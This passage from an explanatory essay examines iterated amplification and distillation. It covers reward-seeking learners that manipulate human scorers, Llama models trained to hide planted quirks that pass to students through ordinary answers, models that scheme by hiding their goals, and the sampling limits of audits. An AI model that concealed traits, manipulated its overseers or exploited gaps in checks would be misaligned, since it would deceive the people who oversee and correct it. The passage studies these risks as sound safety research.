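Some of the million predictors would succeed by luck, so he doubled the number of comparisons to 14 million. If each comparison takes one person a day, that is about 56,000 years of work at 250 days a year. Christiano thought that clever mathematics could reduce this to a small number of comparisons for each bad predictor, but he had already become pessimistic about this version for other reasons. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly make the plan unworkable. By that standard, the roughly doubled computation in the 2018 puzzles is acceptable, but those puzzles included no checks of this kind.

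### Copying answers or earning approval

Both sides treated imitation as safer than reward. In the same comment thread, the reader who had counted the imitated humans called the imitation version of the scheme safe and the reward version unsafe. A student that imitates the group has no incentive to find an answer the group would never have written, but if the group only scores its answers, the student can look for whatever gets the highest score, as in the best-of-n example with invented sources.

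Yudkowsky expects this to go badly if the learner is much more capable than the people scoring it, because people "are not secure systems" and a smart enough learner would find ways to make them approve. Christiano answers that the learner should never be much more capable than its overseer. The overseer in each round is H together with many copies of the latest model, so it should be smarter than the student it scores. This holds only if amplification produces a stronger overseer, and the evidence so far suggests that depends on the task. For instance, Anthropic found that a single model call graded its research reports better than separate judges for each quality.

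Another commenter asked whether rewarding each action for how reasonable it looks would teach a model to create situations in which reasonable actions look impressive, like a villain who stages a threat in order to defeat it in public. The suggested remedy was to reward the change in how good the situation seems to a human, $V$. Over a series of situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ the rewards add up to

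$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = V(s_n) - V(s_0).$$

If staging the threat lowers $V$ from 10 to 4 and defeating it brings $V$ back to 10, the villain gets a reward of −6 and then +6, for a total of 0. The commenter objected that the sum depends only on the final situation, so the model would again be maximizing an outcome, which narrow training was supposed to prevent. The reply was that this is acceptable over short periods, when people can judge actions without waiting for consequences they don't understand. MONA's myopic approval is a stricter version of this answer.

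Developers now more commonly train with reward, so they are most likely to build the version for which the inductive argument is weakest. Adding a KL penalty can keep the student close to an imitation of the group, but the student could still give rare harmful answers even if the average KL divergence is small.

### Overseers that fail on purpose

A tree can also be unreliable without misaligned goals. If each call has an independent 1% chance of failing badly and an answer needs ten calls, about 10% of answers will contain a failed call. Running every call three times and taking the majority lowers the failure rate to 0.03% per call and 0.3% per ten calls, but takes three times the compute. Like the majority votes described earlier, this doesn't help against a flaw that all the copies share.

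Distillation itself could raise or lower the failure rate. An independent researcher, funded and advised by Christiano, set out to measure this effect around 2020, using a repaired version of the code from the 2018 puzzles. He added a setting that made the overseer give wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained a tiny model on an easy version of permutation powering. Without faults, the model got close to 100% accuracy after about 4,000 training steps, or about 25 minutes on an ordinary computer. With faults, the trained model X became more reliable than the amplified system it was learning from.

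This is encouraging, and it fits Yu and colleagues' result, in which a student learned to join the last letters of words from a teacher that was usually wrong. In the 2018 experiments, which had no such faults, X was slightly less accurate than the amplified system.

The test was very small, and the researcher reported that his mistakes had spoiled some of the other results. He meant to repeat the experiment with reinforcement learning, where a student might learn to seek out cases in which a faulty overseer gives undeserved rewards, but he left the field while still planning it. The reinforcement learning experiment would have been more informative, because training removes random faults most easily, while an overseer that always accepts the same bad argument gives the student something consistent to learn.

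### Traits that pass through ordinary answers

The most direct evidence on whether a hidden trait passes to a student comes from language models with planted traits. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used 14 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each given a different secret "quirk" by other researchers. For example, one subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another becomes much more peppy as a conversation goes on. The models had also been trained not to admit their quirks when asked.

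Prasanna and colleagues collected each teacher model's replies to general chat questions and trained a student, an ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, on them for 2,000 steps of 16 examples. The student was trained to match the teacher's 20 highest next-token probabilities. They then asked the teacher and student 50 questions four times each, such as what makes the model different from other AI assistants. The system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) varied in how strongly it encouraged disclosure. The figures are averages over the 14 quirks, and the student's are from the checkpoint with the highest confession rate.

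| System prompt | Teacher confesses | Student confesses |
|---|---|---|
| General description of a fictional model | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly for hidden behavior | 22% | 65% |

The students picked up knowledge of the quirk and, more weakly, the habit of hiding it from the teacher's unremarkable answers. For some quirks, the confession rate rose early in training and then fell, probably because the student learned the quirk before it learned to hide it. This pattern largely disappeared when the teacher had never learned to hide its quirk.

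Picking the best checkpoint somewhat inflates the students' results, but a control experiment rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that students would confess this often whatever their teacher. When the teacher was a Llama model with no quirk, students "confessed" to 12 of the 14 quirks at most 1.5% of the time at any checkpoint. For the other two, emotional bonding with users and self-promotion, the rate was 16.5%, because the models tended to invent similar goals when pressed. Students of teachers that had these quirks reached 100% and 97%.

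Surprisingly, students confessed to quirks even when their training examples didn't appear to display them. Prasanna and colleagues had another model flag every training example in which the teacher displayed its quirk. The flagged share ranged from about 0.01% of examples for one quirk to over 80% for another. Students trained without the flagged examples confessed about as often as students trained on everything. The peppiness quirk, becoming more peppy over a conversation, couldn't appear in training examples with only one reply. Students of the teacher with this quirk still described the escalation, and they confessed over 80% of the time under the direct prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher.

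This is called subliminal learning, and Prasanna and colleagues credit its discovery to Cloud and colleagues in 2025. A model's traits affect its word choices in ways that no reader would notice, and a student that learns to reproduce those choices can acquire the traits. The effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same pretrained network. When Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data, the gains in confession were much smaller. The gains were also smaller when the teachers had learned concealment through a different training method, which seems to have left them with little awareness of their own quirks.

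This matters for iterated amplification, because its student and teacher nearly always share an origin. The copies that answer the subquestions are earlier versions of the student. If one of them has a hidden trait, a person could read every target, find nothing wrong, and still pass the trait on to the next version. The transfer might be weaker than in these experiments, because a tree's final answer is text without probabilities, and students trained on text alone confessed less often. If a human wrote the combined answer, that would also break much of the connection between teacher and student. But no one has tested this with a tree, and in the 2018 design a model, H′, wrote the great majority of the final answers.

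The same experiments also tested whether a weaker student could learn math from a skilled teacher without picking up the teacher's hidden fondness for owls, wolves or elephants. Two methods worked without losing the improvement in math. One uses a smaller set of examples and repeats them more often, keeping the total at 16,000 presentations. The other, inoculation prompting, adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, so the student has less need to acquire the trait to fit the examples. The researchers measured the fondness by asking the student questions like what its favorite animal is, and such a preference is very different from a dangerous goal.

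Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* goes further, suggesting that distillation could remove misalignment. A model may learn to exploit flaws in its reward during training, which could push it towards scheming, meaning that it hides its real goals while appearing to cooperate. If developers distilled it using only data without such exploits, the new model might not scheme. This works only if scheming depends on those visible exploits. The quirks did not depend on visible examples, since they survived the removal of every flagged one. But scheming that a model developed under pressure from rewards may differ from a quirk that researchers planted with synthetic documents, and no existing test model reliably gets past audits by scheming, so the idea remains unconfirmed.

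A student can also behave better than the model it came from in a way the slow procedure was designed to achieve. Yu and colleagues' student, for example, became less swayed by a user's misleading hints. The trait was in the answers, and training strengthened it. This is consistent with the quirk experiments, because in both cases the student learned the regularities in the teacher's answers, whether or not anyone intended them.

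### What the overseer can no longer read

A decomposition tree records the steps that led to its answer. An overseer of the transit tree can open the node on costs and ask who chose the discount rate, but a model that answers directly has no such node. Christiano's informed oversight requires the overseer to have insight into how the student reached its answer, so discarding the steps removes the most readable source of that insight at the point in the loop where the plan depends on it.

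A written chain of thought is only a partial substitute for a tree's record, since Palandye and colleagues' model often reached right answers with incoherent explanations. The tree's record is better evidence of how an answer was reached, as long as the later calls can't see the original question and solve it again. Latent reasoning leaves even less to read than a written chain of thought.

The developer can avoid some of this loss by keeping the tree after training and using it to check a random sample of the student's answers. Checking one answer in a hundred with the 161-call tree adds an average of about 1.6 calls per question. Drawing the sample after the student has answered prevents the student from behaving differently on the answers that will be checked. But a developer who audits 10,000 out of a million answers has a 37% chance of missing a harmful difference that occurs once in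 10,000. Questions like the transit comparison also have no single right answer, so someone would have to decide whether a disagreement reflects a flaw in the student or a reasonable difference in judgment. The tree's steps would help with that decision, but they show only how the tree reached its answer.

Training on node pairs would preserve the record, but the tree would then have to run on every question. The student could instead write a short account of its reasoning along with the answer, which would take less compute. However, it could learn to give false reasons if the teacher's traces contain them, as in the watery-coffee example from Yu and colleagues' judge.
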